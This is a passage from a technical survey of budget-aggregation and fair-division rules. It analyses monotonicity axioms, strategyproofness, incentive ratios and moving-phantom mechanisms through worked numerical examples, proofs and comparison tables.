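The argument also shows how large the reward for lying must be. If x loses money, the gains from the two opposite lies add up to (v′_x − v_x) times x's loss, so at least one of them is positive. In the nine-voter example, the voter who likes both a and d gains $154 by approving only a, while a voter who likes only a would lose $146 by approving both. The difference is $8, the amount d loses. So a rule can come very close to satisfying preference-monotonicity and still give a large reward for lying.

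The proof also works when dollars don't all count equally, provided utility is a sum over projects of v_x times some increasing function of δ(x). Cobb-Douglas utility has this form once we take logarithms, as long as no project receives zero. Leontief utility does not have this form, because it depends only on the smallest ratio of funding to value.

### Where Leontief utility breaks the link

Brandt and colleagues note that strategyproofness does not imply preference-monotonicity for Leontief utility, even when all values are 0 or 1. Suppose a single donor gives $1 to be split among projects a, b and c, and the rule can return only (0.2, 0.8, 0) or (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). It always picks the one that is better for her according to her ballot, so she can never gain by lying.

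If she approves only a, both splits give her 0.2, and the rule breaks the tie by choosing the two-project split. If she approves a and b, both splits still give her 0.2, because a gets less than b in both, but the rule now chooses the three-project split. Project b's share therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when she starts to approve it.

This happens because she is indifferent between the two-project and three-project splits. Under linear utility, approving b would break the tie in b's favour, since the two-project split would give her utility 1 and the three-project split only 0.7. Under Leontief utility, approving b does not change her utility while b has more than she needs, so strategyproofness does not restrict how the rule breaks the tie. If b did limit her utility at the old distribution, strategyproofness alone would keep b's share from falling, as in the proof for the EDR.

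The example is contrived, and it wastes money, since 80 cents go elsewhere when a donor approves only a. It also depends on nobody else caring about b. Suppose a second donor approves b, and the rule uses only donor 1's ballot to divide the whole pool in the same proportions. If donor 1 approves both a and b, she can report only a without being worse off, and b's share rises from 50% to 80%. This is a successful joint lie, so the rule is not group-strategyproof.

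Under Leontief utility, every efficient and group-strategyproof rule is preference-monotonic. Suppose donor i's value for x rises, x still receives more than she needs it to, and the distribution moves from δ to δ′.

1. Her utility at δ is the same under her old and new values. Strategyproofness in both directions then makes her indifferent between δ and δ′, whichever values are the true ones.
2. If another donor preferred either distribution, donor i could misreport to bring it about, and the pair would gain at no cost to donor i. Group-strategyproofness rules this out, so every donor is indifferent.
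3. If x had lost money, it would have had some at δ. By the test for efficiency, x was then critical for some donor, and the cut would have hurt her. So x has not lost money.

### Preference-monotonic rules that reward lies

The simplest rule that is preference-monotone but not strategyproof is the uncoordinated rule, which splits each donor's money in proportion to her values. Under linear utility, a donor who gives $100 and values two projects at 2 and 1 gets a utility of about 167 from her donation if she reports honestly, and 200 if she names only her favourite.

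Approval ballots do not allow that kind of exaggeration, but voters can still manipulate some preference-monotonic rules. One is the sequential utilitarian rule, which raises the weights of voters who have not yet paid until another project reaches the target. For example, suppose five voters have $100 each and cast the ballots {a}, {a}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {c}.

| Third voter's ballot | a | b | c | Total for a and b |
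|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, the truth | 300 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| {b} | 200 | 150 | 150 | 350 |

When she is honest, a has three approvals and collects $300, including her $100. The weights of the last two voters then rise to 1.5, which brings c to the target of 3 but b only to 2.5, so c gets the remaining $200. If she names only b, every project has two approvals and all reach the target at once. Her $100 goes to b, and the fourth voter splits her own $100 between b and c. The lie works because two other voters will pay for a anyway, so she can use her money to attract some of the fourth voter's money to b. Preference-monotonicity still holds, since a has lost a supporter and has less money. The Nash product rule gives the same two distributions here, so the same lie works under it.

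Under Cobb-Douglas utility, the EDR is still preference-monotonic but no longer strategyproof. In the earlier example of two donors with $6 each, one supporting a and b and the other b and c, the equilibrium (4, 4, 4) gives each donor a utility of 16. Brandt and colleagues point out that if donor 1 claims to care only about a, the distribution becomes (6, 3, 3) and her utility rises to 6 × 3 = 18, because donor 2 still pays for b. Donor 2's utility falls from 16 to 9. If donor 2 then claimed to care only about c, b would get nothing and both donors' utility would be 0. Under Leontief utility, donor 1's lie would lower her utility from 4 to 3.

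### What payments would change

In the five-voter example, a voter who truly approves a and b gains $50 by naming only b. A voter who truly approves only b would lose $150 by naming both, because b would get nothing. If voters value a dollar of their own as much as a dollar for a project they approve, a fee between $50 and $150 for submitting the ballot {b} would deter both lies.

Auction theorists work with fees of this kind. Mishra and Roy (2013), in *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains*, set out the general problem. An agent of type t, meaning a list of how much she values each alternative, gets t(f(t)) − p(t) when the rule f picks an alternative and she pays p(t). The rule is implementable if some payment function p makes honesty optimal for every type. Writing the two no-gain inequalities for types s and t and adding them makes the payments cancel, which leaves

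t(f(t)) − t(f(s)) + s(f(s)) − s(f(t)) ≥ 0.

This is the same inequality as the one for linear utility above. Economists call it weak monotonicity or two-cycle monotonicity. Every implementable rule satisfies it, but the converse holds only under some conditions.

- For the sale of a single object, Roger Myerson's 1981 work implies that it is enough. A rule is implementable exactly when a bidder who wins at one value also wins at every higher value, with the others' bids fixed. The winner pays the lowest value at which she would still have won.
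- For general types, Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that a stronger condition is necessary and sufficient. The sum must be nonnegative around every cycle of types, however long.
- Sushil Bikhchandani and co-authors proved in 2006 that cycles of two types suffice in many settings where the possible types form a convex set, meaning that the average of two possible types is also possible. Michael Saks and Lan Yu had extended this to all convex sets of types in a 2005 paper.

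The set of approval preferences is not convex. If one agent values three alternatives at (2, 2, 0) and another at (3, 0, 3), the average is (2.5, 1, 1.5), which no longer divides the alternatives into worthless ones and acceptable ones of equal value. Mishra and Roy show that for a large class of such preferences two-cycle monotonicity is not sufficient, and that cycles of up to three types are needed. These results cover rules that choose one of finitely many alternatives outright, so they do not directly apply to dividing a budget.

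Even where the inequality is sufficient, it is sufficient only because of the payments. Honesty requires that neither of the two lies be profitable, but the inequality requires only that their gains sum to zero or less. A payment can shift gain from one lie to the other until neither is profitable. Without payments, the fee is zero for every ballot, but the five-voter example needs a fee between $50 and $150.

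When there are several projects, preference-monotonicity is also weaker than two-cycle monotonicity, because it compares only reports that differ in one value. Raising her value for x might give x $1 more and y $2 less, and then raising her value for y might give y $1 more and x $2 less. Each step satisfies preference-monotonicity, but each project ends up with $1 less even though she values both more.

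Donation pools and public budgets could in principle charge fees too, but this does not fit their purpose. Brandt and colleagues observe that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the standard way to make honesty optimal with payments, collects money that it then has to burn. In their model, every dollar reaches a project, and a donor's payment does not depend on her report. Sending the fees to the projects would change the distribution, and therefore also the incentives the fees were supposed to correct.

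### Efficiency, honesty and something for everyone

As mentioned earlier, no efficient and strategyproof rule for approval ballots gives every voter something. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong conjectured this in 2005, and Brandl and colleagues found the proof with a computer. The proof uses 386 profiles, but each step is simple enough to check by hand.

The starting profile has the ballots {a}, {b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. Projects a and b must both get money, since one voter approves only a and another approves only b. Projects c and d cannot both get money, because moving a dollar from c to a and a dollar from d to b would help the first two voters and leave the other four as they were.

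Suppose d gets nothing, and the third voter changes her ballot from {a, c} to {a, b, c}. If the new ballot is her true one, she could still report {a, c} and have the whole budget spent on projects she approves. A strategyproof rule must therefore also spend the whole budget on projects she approves when she is honest, so d still gets nothing. Project c gets nothing either, since everyone who now approves c also approves b, and the money would do more good on b, so all the money now goes to a and b.

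The proof continues in this way, changing one ballot at a time, through 190 profiles after the first, until it returns to the starting profile and contradicts the assumption that d gets nothing there. A separate chain of 195 profiles contradicts the assumption that d gets money.

Every lie in the proof puts the entire budget on projects the liar approves, so the impossibility holds even for rules that prevent only these extreme lies.

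The utilitarian, conditional utilitarian and Nash product rules each lack one of the three properties. The conflict disappears if preference-monotonicity replaces strategyproofness, because the sequential utilitarian rule satisfies preference-monotonicity and the other two properties. Under Leontief utility the conflict does not arise, since the EDR has all three properties.

### How much can a lie gain?

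Some efficient rules that give everyone a share must reward lies. Aziz and colleagues measure how large this reward can be with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any voter, in any profile, can multiply her utility by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The results below are for approval ballots.

| Rule | Preference-monotonic | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | 1 |
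| Conditional utilitarian | yes | 1 |
| Nash product | no | 2 |
| Leximin | no | grows with the number of projects |
| Sequential utilitarian | yes | grows with the number of voters |
| Maximum payment | yes | grows with the number of voters |

Preference-monotonicity does not prevent large gains from misreporting. One of the paper's profiles, with 100 voters and $100 each, has 47 ballots for {a}, 3 for {a, b}, 48 for {b, c} and 2 for {c}. Under the maximum payment rule, b has 51 supporters and collects $5,100, a then collects $4,700 and c gets $200. If one of the two voters who want only c also approves a, then a and b both have 51 supporters. With ties broken in favour of a, a collects $5,100 first and c collects the remaining $4,900, more than 24 times what it got before.

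Under the Nash product rule, no voter can more than double her utility by lying. The proof reuses the inequality that bounded the rule's violations of preference-monotonicity. For any other distribution, the ratios of the n voters' utilities there to their utilities at the rule's distribution sum to at most n. Let p be the rule's distribution when voter i is honest, q its distribution when she lies, and r its distribution when she does not vote.

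1. The other n − 1 voters' ratios u_j(r)/u_j(p) add up to at most n, so their average is at most n/(n − 1). Their product is therefore at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is less than e ≈ 2.72. Voter i's presence can only reduce the product of the others' utilities by a factor of less than e.
2. The same is true when she lies, so the others' product at q is more than 1/e times their product at r. Their product at r is the highest possible, so it is at least as high as at p. The ratios u_j(q)/u_j(p) of the other voters therefore have a product of more than 1/e.
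3. If n − 1 positive numbers have a product of more than 1/e, their sum is more than (n − 1) · e^(−1/(n−1)), which is more than n − 2. Since all n ratios add up to at most n, voter i's own ratio is less than 2.

The argument works for any concave utility function, including linear and Leontief utility. Aziz and colleagues also extend it to coalitions, showing that no group can more than double every member's utility by misreporting.

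Under the Nash product rule, lying can multiply a voter's utility by a factor as close to 2 as we like. Suppose there are twenty voters. Three have the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, nine approve only a, and eight approve b, c and d. The rule gives a about 57% of the budget and the other three projects 14.3% each, so the voter with ballot {a, b} gets 71.3%. If she approves only b, the rule gives a 55% and b 45%, so the whole budget goes to projects she likes. This happens because the eight voters are indifferent among b, c and d, and her lie moves their share to b. In larger versions of this example, her utility from voting honestly falls towards half the budget, while lying still gets her all of it.

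Average fair share is the guarantee that the Nash product rule gives to groups with a common project. Aziz and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a ratio of at least 2. The same bound applies to every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities. It also applies to every efficient rule that gives each group its proportional share, if the rule treats voters alike and projects alike and ignores approvals for projects that get nothing.

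The paper's experiments are more reassuring than its guarantee that nobody can more than double her utility by lying. In almost every simulated election, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash product rule, but the gains were never substantial. Voters could gain much more by lying under the leximin and maximum payment rules. The sequential utilitarian rule did far better on average than its poor worst-case ratio suggests, so that ratio may matter little in practice.

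### Why Leontief donors have only one candidate

Greger proves that under Leontief utility the EDR is the only continuous and group-strategyproof rule that always stays in the core. The gifts of $900 and $100 show why other distributions fail. The split (310, 310, 310, 70) is in the core because, acting alone, donor 1 could give A, B and C only $300 each, and donor 2 could give C and D only $50 each. But suppose a rule returned this split, and donor 2 then claimed to support only D. She could now give D $100 on her own, so the core would require D to get at least $100. Donor 1 could still give her three charities $300 each, so the rule would have to return (300, 300, 300, 100). Donor 2's true utility would rise from 70 to 100, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

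The general proof makes the same change for every donor. Let δ be the distribution that some rule with the three properties returns. The rule must be efficient. For any distribution, there is a profile in which the core forces the rule to return that distribution, and all the donors together could report that profile whenever doing so would benefit them.

Now let each donor's values change gradually until she values only the projects that were critical for her at δ, in the same proportions as before. By continuity, small steps do not make new projects critical. At each step, strategyproofness keeps her utility the same, and group-strategyproofness keeps everyone else's the same, by the earlier argument about pairs of donors. No other distribution gives all donors the same utilities as an efficient one, so the rule still returns δ.

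At the end of this process, donors value only their critical projects. If δ were not the equilibrium, some group's critical projects would together receive less than the group had contributed. Its members could then withdraw and increase the funding of all those projects by the same proportion. Each of them would be better off, which would contradict the core property. So δ is the equilibrium for the new values. Since the critical projects have not changed, the same gifts make δ the equilibrium for the original values too.

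Greger also considers whether each condition is necessary. Without the core condition, a rule that always divides the money equally among all projects would satisfy the other conditions. Without group-strategyproofness, so would rules that slightly adjust the EDR's results with two projects. Greger conjectures that continuity is also necessary, but has not proved it.

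## What happens when the budget is fixed and voters propose whole divisions?

Voters can propose amounts instead of approving projects or giving them values. A town council with $100 to divide might ask each resident how much should go to new buildings, street cleaning and public safety. Each proposal and the final division must add up to $100. Under most well-known rules for combining such proposals, a project never gets less because a voter moved money to it from other projects. Some rules, including the EDR, can give it less, and whether a rule does this can depend on which projects the voter takes the money from.

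### Where the extra money comes from

Preference-monotonicity compares two profiles that differ in a single value. Profiles cannot differ this way when the budget is fixed, because a voter who proposes $10 more for project a must propose $10 less in total for the others. There are three ways to adapt the axiom, each stricter than the last.

1. She cuts all her other proposals by the same percentage. Preference-monotonicity amounts to this when we convert a donor's values into percentages, because raising one value shrinks all the others by the same factor.
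2. She takes the money from whichever projects she likes but raises none of them. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, call this score-monotonicity. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, had already used the same condition under the name monotonicity.
3. She changes her other proposals in any way, and may even raise some of them. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, word the axiom this broadly.

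A rule f is score-monotonic if f(P′)(x) ≥ f(P)(x) whenever P′ differs from P only in voter i's proposal, with p′_{i,x} > p_{i,x} and p′_{i,y} ≤ p_{i,y} for every other project y.

The EDR satisfies the axiom when cuts are proportional but is not score-monotonic. Suppose two voters control $50 each, and the EDR uses their proposals as their values. Voter 1 proposes (0, 50, 50) for a, b and c, and voter 2 proposes (50, 50, 0). Each project gets $33.33. Voter 1 then raises her proposal for a to $25. If she takes $12.50 each from b and c, the result doesn't change. If she takes all $25 from b, the EDR returns (25, 25, 50), so a loses $8.33. Voter 1 now wants c to have twice as much as b, so her money moves from b to c. Voter 2 wants a and b to be equal, so some of her money moves from a to b. Since a voter who revises a budget has no reason to cut everything else by the same percentage, score-monotonicity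 seems the better test in this setting.

Almost no rule satisfies the broadest wording of monotonicity. If two profiles contain the same proposals for a, neither has less support for a than the other, so a must receive the same amount in both. Its funding can therefore depend only on the proposals for a. Elkind and colleagues prove that, with three or more projects, the average is the only rule that has this property, treats all voters alike and gives a project the proposed amount whenever all voters propose the same amount for it. Briman and colleagues describe several median-based rules as monotone, but these rules satisfy only score-monotonicity, not the broader wording that Briman and colleagues themselves use.

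### Averages, medians and two rules that fail

The average gives each project the mean of the amounts voters propose for it. It is the uncoordinated rule with equal contributions, and it passes all three versions of the axiom. But it rewards exaggeration. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two voters propose (100, 0) and (50, 50), so the average is (75, 25). The second voter can get exactly the (50, 50) she wants by proposing (0, 100) instead.

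The median is harder to manipulate, because a voter who is already above it can't raise it by proposing more. But separate medians rarely add up to the budget. Suppose three voters propose dividing $100 as (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10). The medians are 50, 50 and 10, which add up to $110. Dividing each by 1.1 to fit the budget gives about (45.45, 45.45, 9.09).

Elkind and colleagues prove that this rescaled median is score-monotonic. When a voter moves money to a, the median for a cannot fall and the other medians cannot rise, so a's fraction of the sum of all the medians cannot fall.

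Rescaling can violate monotonicity in its broadest wording. In an example adapted from theirs, three voters divide $100 among a, b and c, proposing (50, 0, 50), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). The medians are 50, 0 and 50, so a gets $50. The first voter then switches to (55, 45, 0). The median for a is still 50, but the median for b rises to 45, and the medians now sum to $145. After rescaling to $100, a gets $34.48, even though the first voter proposed $5 more for it. This doesn't violate score-monotonicity, because that voter also proposed more for b.

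A small change to the rescaled median makes it fail score-monotonicity too. The Optimism Collective, which governs a blockchain network, has paid over $100 million to projects it judges useful. In its third funding round, it took the median of only the positive votes for each project and then rescaled. Ignoring the rule's minimum thresholds, suppose two voters propose (60, 40) and (0, 100).

| Voter 2's proposal | Median for a | Median for b | Funding of a after rescaling |
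|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 60 | 70 | 46.15 |
| (10, 90) | 35 | 65 | 35.00 |

The rule ignores voter 2's zero but counts her $10, which lowers a's median from 60 to 35. The drop comes before any rescaling, so rescaling isn't the cause this time. Briman and colleagues list this rule as non-monotonic, and the next round's rule, which counted zeros, as monotonic.

Elkind and colleagues compare eight rules, and only the egalitarian rule fails score-monotonicity. That rule minimizes the largest distance between any voter's proposal and the outcome, where distance is the sum of the gaps across projects. Suppose four voters propose dividing $100 among four projects as (100, 0, 0, 0), (50, 25, 25, 0), (0, 50, 0, 50) and (0, 0, 50, 50). The rule returns (50, 0, 0, 50), and every voter's distance is $100. If voter 1 moves $50 from the first project to the fourth, the rule returns (20, 20, 20, 40),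 and every distance is $80. The fourth project loses $10 because voter 1 wants more for it. Once she wants money for both the first and fourth projects, the rule can shift some to the second and third, which the other voters also want. They leave open whether the rule can fail with only three voters or three projects.

### How phantom votes keep the total right

Freeman and colleagues found a way to use medians without rescaling. Their moving-phantom mechanisms add the same n + 1 artificial votes, called phantoms, to the n real ones for each project. All phantoms start at zero. As they rise, each project's median rises or stays the same, and the mechanism stops when the medians add up to the budget.

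Independent markets, the best-known of these mechanisms, spaces the phantoms evenly. For the proposals (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10), it uses four phantoms.

| Phantoms | Median for a | Median for b | Median for c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 125 |

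In the row that adds up to $100, the seven votes for a are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and the middle one is 40. The result is (40, 40, 20).

Now suppose voter 3 moves $30 from a to c and proposes (60, 0, 40). If the phantoms did not move, the median for c would rise from 20 to 40 and the other two medians would stay at 40, for a total of $120, which exceeds the $100 budget. The phantoms therefore have to move down to 0, 16.67, 33.33 and 50, and each project gets $33.33. This reduces c's gain, but c still gets $13.33 more than before.

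The same reasoning shows that every moving-phantom mechanism is score-monotonic. Suppose a voter raises their proposed share for x and no other share. If the phantoms stay fixed, the median for x cannot fall and no other median can rise.

- If the total is now too low, the phantoms slide up. This can only raise the median for x further.
- If the total is now too high, the phantoms slide down. No other project then receives more than it did before, and x receives the rest of the budget, so x cannot have lost money.

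Under the rescaled median, x's funding is also a fraction of a sum, but the other medians can be too large or too small for the budget by any amount. The phantoms remove that mismatch before the final division is calculated.

Freeman and colleagues also prove that these mechanisms are strategyproof for voters who want to minimize the distance between the outcome and their ideal. With the phantoms fixed, a lie either leaves a project's median unchanged or pushes it away from what the voter wants. If the medians move by a total of D dollars, her distance grows by D. The phantoms then slide to restore the total, but this moves the medians by at most D dollars, so it reduces her distance by at most D and she gains nothing by lying.

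The name "independent markets" comes from another way to reach the same result, in which each project has its own market with the same quantity of a good for sale. Every voter has $1 to spend in each market and will pay, per unit, up to the fraction of the budget she proposed for that project. In the example, each market sells five units. For a, voters 2 and 3 will pay up to $0.50 and $0.90 per unit. At a price of $0.40 they buy 2.5 units each, which clears the market, so a gets 40% of the budget.

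### Efficiency, strategyproofness and proportionality

Proportionality is a weak condition here because it applies only when each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single project. It then requires each project's share of the budget to match its share of the voters. Averaging the proposals satisfies this condition, but the utilitarian rule, which minimises the total distance between the chosen division and the voters' proposals, does not. If 100 voters want everything for one school and 99 want everything for another, the utilitarian rule gives the first school the whole budget.

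Freeman and colleagues show that the utilitarian rule, with ties broken towards the most equal division, is a moving-phantom mechanism whose phantoms move to the top one at a time. The rule is therefore score-monotonic and strategyproof. It is also the only efficient moving-phantom mechanism.

The independent markets mechanism is proportional, but it can choose one division when every voter would prefer another. If two voters propose (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20), it returns (60, 20, 20), although both want a to have $80. Both would prefer (80, 10, 10).

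With two projects, one rule is efficient, strategyproof and proportional. It places the phantoms at equal distances from 0 to 100 and takes the median. With three or more projects, Brandt, Greger and colleagues prove in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (2024) that no rule has all three properties. This holds whether voters judge a division by its total distance from their ideal or by the largest gap on any one project. Monotonicity plays no part in this conflict, since the average, the utilitarian rule and independent markets are all score-monotonic, and each lacks at least one of the three properties.

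The impossibility depends on how voters judge budgets that are not their ideal. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) gives the example of a voter whose ideal is (50, 30, 20). Two of the alternatives it offers her are (41, 30, 29) and (43, 26, 31). If she judges them by their distance from her ideal, she should choose (41, 30, 29), which is 18 away, over (43, 26, 31), which is 22 away. Under Leontief utility she should choose (43, 26, 31), which is worth 0.86 to her, over (41, 30, 29), which is worth 0.82.

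Brandt and colleagues show that with Leontief utility the EDR is proportional, efficient and strategyproof, so the conflict disappears. Independent markets remains score-monotonic but is no longer strategyproof. In the two-voter example, voter 1 can report (82, 18, 0) instead of (80, 20, 0), which changes the result to (62, 18, 20) and raises her smallest ratio from 0.75 to 0.775.

### What proportionality costs

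If strategyproofness and proportionality matter most, we still have to choose among the proportional rules. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, measure a rule by how far its result can be from the average proposal. For three projects, they propose a moving-phantom mechanism whose distance from the average is never much more than two thirds of the budget. This distance counts each dollar moved between projects twice, so about $33 of every $100 can be on different projects than in the average. De Berg and colleagues later found strategyproof rules that are not moving-phantom mechanisms, but proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a distance below two thirds if it is continuous and treats voters alike and projects alike.

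*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) instead compares rules by total overlap, where a voter's overlap is the amount of money spent as she proposed. Its new mechanism, UtilProp, moves the phantoms one at a time, as the utilitarian rule does, but stops each one at its evenly spaced position. With three voters, those positions are 100, 66.67, 33.33 and 0. For the proposals (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10), UtilProp returns (45, 45, 10), with a total overlap of $200, while independent markets returns (40, 40, 20), with a total overlap of $190. The paper proves that no other proportional moving-phantom mechanism has more total overlap than UtilProp, whatever the proposals.

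Even so, proportionality can greatly reduce total overlap. Suppose the budget is $100, ten of 100 voters want all of it for a shared project, and each of the other ninety wants it all for a project of her own. A proportional rule must give $10 to the shared project and $1 to each of the others, for a total overlap of 10 × $10 + 90 × $1 = $190. Giving the shared project everything would produce $1,000. For 100 voters, this is the worst case under UtilProp. The comparison counts only dollars, though, and giving the shared project everything leaves ninety voters with nothing.

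Cembrano and colleagues also extend decomposability to this setting. Each voter controls an equal part of the budget and may pay only for projects that receive no more than she proposed. They prove that no decomposable rule can both treat projects alike and be strategyproof. Their proof uses two voters, one who proposes (50, 50, 0) and one who proposes (33.33, 33.33, 33.33).

Such a rule must give a and b the same amount. If that amount were more than $33.33, voter 2 could pay only for c, which would then get her whole $50, more than anyone proposed. If it were less, c would get more than $33.33, and nobody could pay for it. So each project gets $33.33. If voter 1 instead proposes (41.67, 29.17, 29.17), similar reasoning shows that the rule must return exactly her proposal. This reduces the distance from her true ideal from $66.67 to $58.33, so she gains by misreporting it.

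The same two profiles show that no such rule is score-monotonic. Voter 1 raises her proposal for c from nothing to $29.17 and cuts her proposals for the other two projects, but c's funding falls from $33.33 to $29.17. This explains why the EDR fails. It treats projects alike, and it is decomposable in this sense because a voter's smallest ratio of funding to proposal can never exceed 1 when both add up to $100. GreedyDecomp, a decomposable rule that Cembrano and colleagues propose, cannot be score-monotonic either. Its worst-case overlap for a given number of voters matches UtilProp's.

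The table assumes that voters care about distance. All the rules in it treat voters alike and projects alike.

| Rule | Score-monotonic | Strategyproof | Proportional | Efficient | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Rescaled median | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Egalitarian | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Independent markets | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
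| UtilProp | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| EDR | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| GreedyDecomp | no | no | yes | no | yes |

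## How do resource and population monotonicity work when people receive the goods themselves?

Heirs who divide an estate and users who share a computing cluster own the supply in common. Because nobody has contributed anything, the outcome can change when the supply grows or more claimants arrive, but not because someone gives more. Economists have an axiom for each case, and both protect people's utilities rather than projects' funding.

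### Sharing good and bad news

A rule is resource monotonic if no claimant is worse off when the supply of some goods grows and nothing else changes. Hervé Moulin and William Thomson studied this condition in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988). A rule is population monotonic if no earlier claimant is better off when new claimants join and the supply stays the same. Alkan's *Monotonicity and envyfree assignments* (1994) traces the two conditions to John Roemer's work in 1986 and Thomson's in 1983.

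Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, derives resource and population monotonicity from an idea of solidarity. If circumstances change and nobody in the group is responsible, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction. If heirs find a forgotten painting in the attic, none of them earned it, so none should lose by it. Efficiency determines the direction, because an efficient rule cannot make everybody worse off when there is more to divide, and it cannot make all the earlier claimants better off when there are more people to share with.

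The axioms also affect incentives. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, points out that without resource monotonicity a claimant may prefer not to mention the painting. Without population monotonicity, she may prefer not to reveal that another claimant has no right to a share.

Neither axiom makes a rule fair. A rule that gives everything to whoever comes first on a fixed list is efficient and satisfies both axioms, since a larger supply helps the person at the top and hurts nobody, and a newcomer either takes everything or gets nothing. Dividing every good equally is fair and also satisfies both axioms, but it is inefficient when tastes differ. It is difficult to combine the axioms with both efficiency and fairness.

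### What a newcomer brings

A new donor to a pool for public projects brings money, and a park she helps to fund serves everyone who likes it. Contribution-monotonicity ensures that no project loses funding when she joins, so no existing donor is worse off, and some may be better off. (Under linear utility, no efficient rule can guarantee that existing donors won't be worse off.) An heir who joins the division of an estate brings nothing, and the others can't use what she receives. They cannot all gain from her arrival, and population monotonicity requires that none of them do.

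Public projects with a fixed budget fit neither case. Suppose a city has $200 and two voters, one who approves only project a and one who approves only project b, and each project gets $100. If a third voter arrives who approves only b, and each voter now controls a third of the same $200, a gets about $67 and b gets about $133. The first voter loses and the second gains. Population monotonicity would forbid this, but most people would expect a second supporter to help b.

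Resource monotonicity is therefore closer to contribution-monotonicity than population monotonicity is, because both require that nobody lose when the total grows. Neither private-goods axiom covers a newcomer who brings her own goods, because she increases both the supply and the number of claimants.

### Points for heirlooms

Websites such as Spliddit ask each heir to spread 100 points over the items and treat the points as linear utility. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, compare two efficient rules for this setting, assuming that heirs can share an item, for example by taking turns or drawing lots.

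The competitive rule gives every claimant the same budget in an artificial currency and sets prices at which the claimants' best affordable purchases exactly use up the supply. With linear utilities this maximises the product of the claimants' utilities, so it is the private-goods version of the Nash product rule. The egalitarian rule divides each claimant's utility by her value for the whole supply and makes the resulting fractions as equal as efficiency allows.

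In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, three claimants first divide items a, b and c, and then item d turns up.

| Value of | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claimant 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Claimant 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before item d arrives, both rules give each claimant her favourite item, which is worth 3 of her 5 points, or 60%. When d arrives, the competitive rule splits it between claimants 2 and 3 and changes nothing else. Claimants 2 and 3 then have 5 points each out of a possible 9, or 56%, while claimant 1 still has 60%. The egalitarian rule has to equalize these percentages, so it takes 4/59 of item a from claimant 1 and divides it between the other two. Claimant 1's utility falls from 3 to 2.80 because the others have received d, which she doesn't want.

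The competitive rule is resource monotonic. Suppose claimants i and j share good a. The ratio of i's value for a to her total utility must equal j's ratio, because otherwise moving some of a to the one with the higher ratio would increase the product of utilities. So as long as the same people consume the same goods, claimants linked by shared goods have utilities in fixed proportions, which rise or fall together. When the supply grows, such a group has at least as much of everything it consumes, so its members cannot all be worse off, and therefore none of them is. The pattern of who consumes what changes only a limited number of times as the supply grows, and utilities do not jump at those changes, so no one loses over the whole increase.

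For the competitive rule, population monotonicity follows from resource monotonicity in two steps. If a newcomer took her share and left, the remaining claimants could still buy the same bundles at the same prices, so the rule would give them the same bundles as before. If she then gave her share back, they would have more to divide, and by resource monotonicity none of them would lose, so they are all at least as well off without her. The egalitarian rule is also population monotonic.

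### Bidding more for a good and getting less of it

Preference-monotonicity also has a private-goods version, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin call Responsive Shares. If a claimant raises her bid on one good and nothing else changes, her share of that good must not fall. When a rule violates this axiom, the claimant herself gets less of the good she now values more, whereas with public projects it is the more valued project that gets less.

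The egalitarian rule violates Responsive Shares even with two claimants and two goods. Suppose claimant 1 bids 2 for a and 1 for b, and claimant 2 bids 2 for each. Claimant 1 gets 6/7 of a, and claimant 2 gets the rest of a and all of b, so each has 4/7 of her total value. If claimant 1 raises her bid on a to 3, her 6/7 of a would be worth about 64% of her new total, so the rule equalizes the two by reducing her share of a to 4/5. The competitive rule gives her all of a in both cases.

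The proof that the competitive rule has Responsive Shares is long, but a simple case shows the main idea. Suppose a claimant bids v for good a, receives a share s of it, and shares no other good with anyone. Her other goods are worth Δ to her, so her utility is vs + Δ. Suppose she raises her bid to v′ and her share falls to s′, while the pattern of consumption stays the same.

1. The claimants linked to her through a now have more of it and the same other goods. Their utilities move in proportion, so none of them is worse off, and the ratio of their bids on a to their utilities has not risen.
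2. Her own ratio must equal that of anyone she shares a with, so it has not risen either. Turning the ratios upside down gives s′ + Δ/v′ ≥ s + Δ/v.
3. But s′ is less than s, and Δ/v′ is at most Δ/v, so this is impossible.

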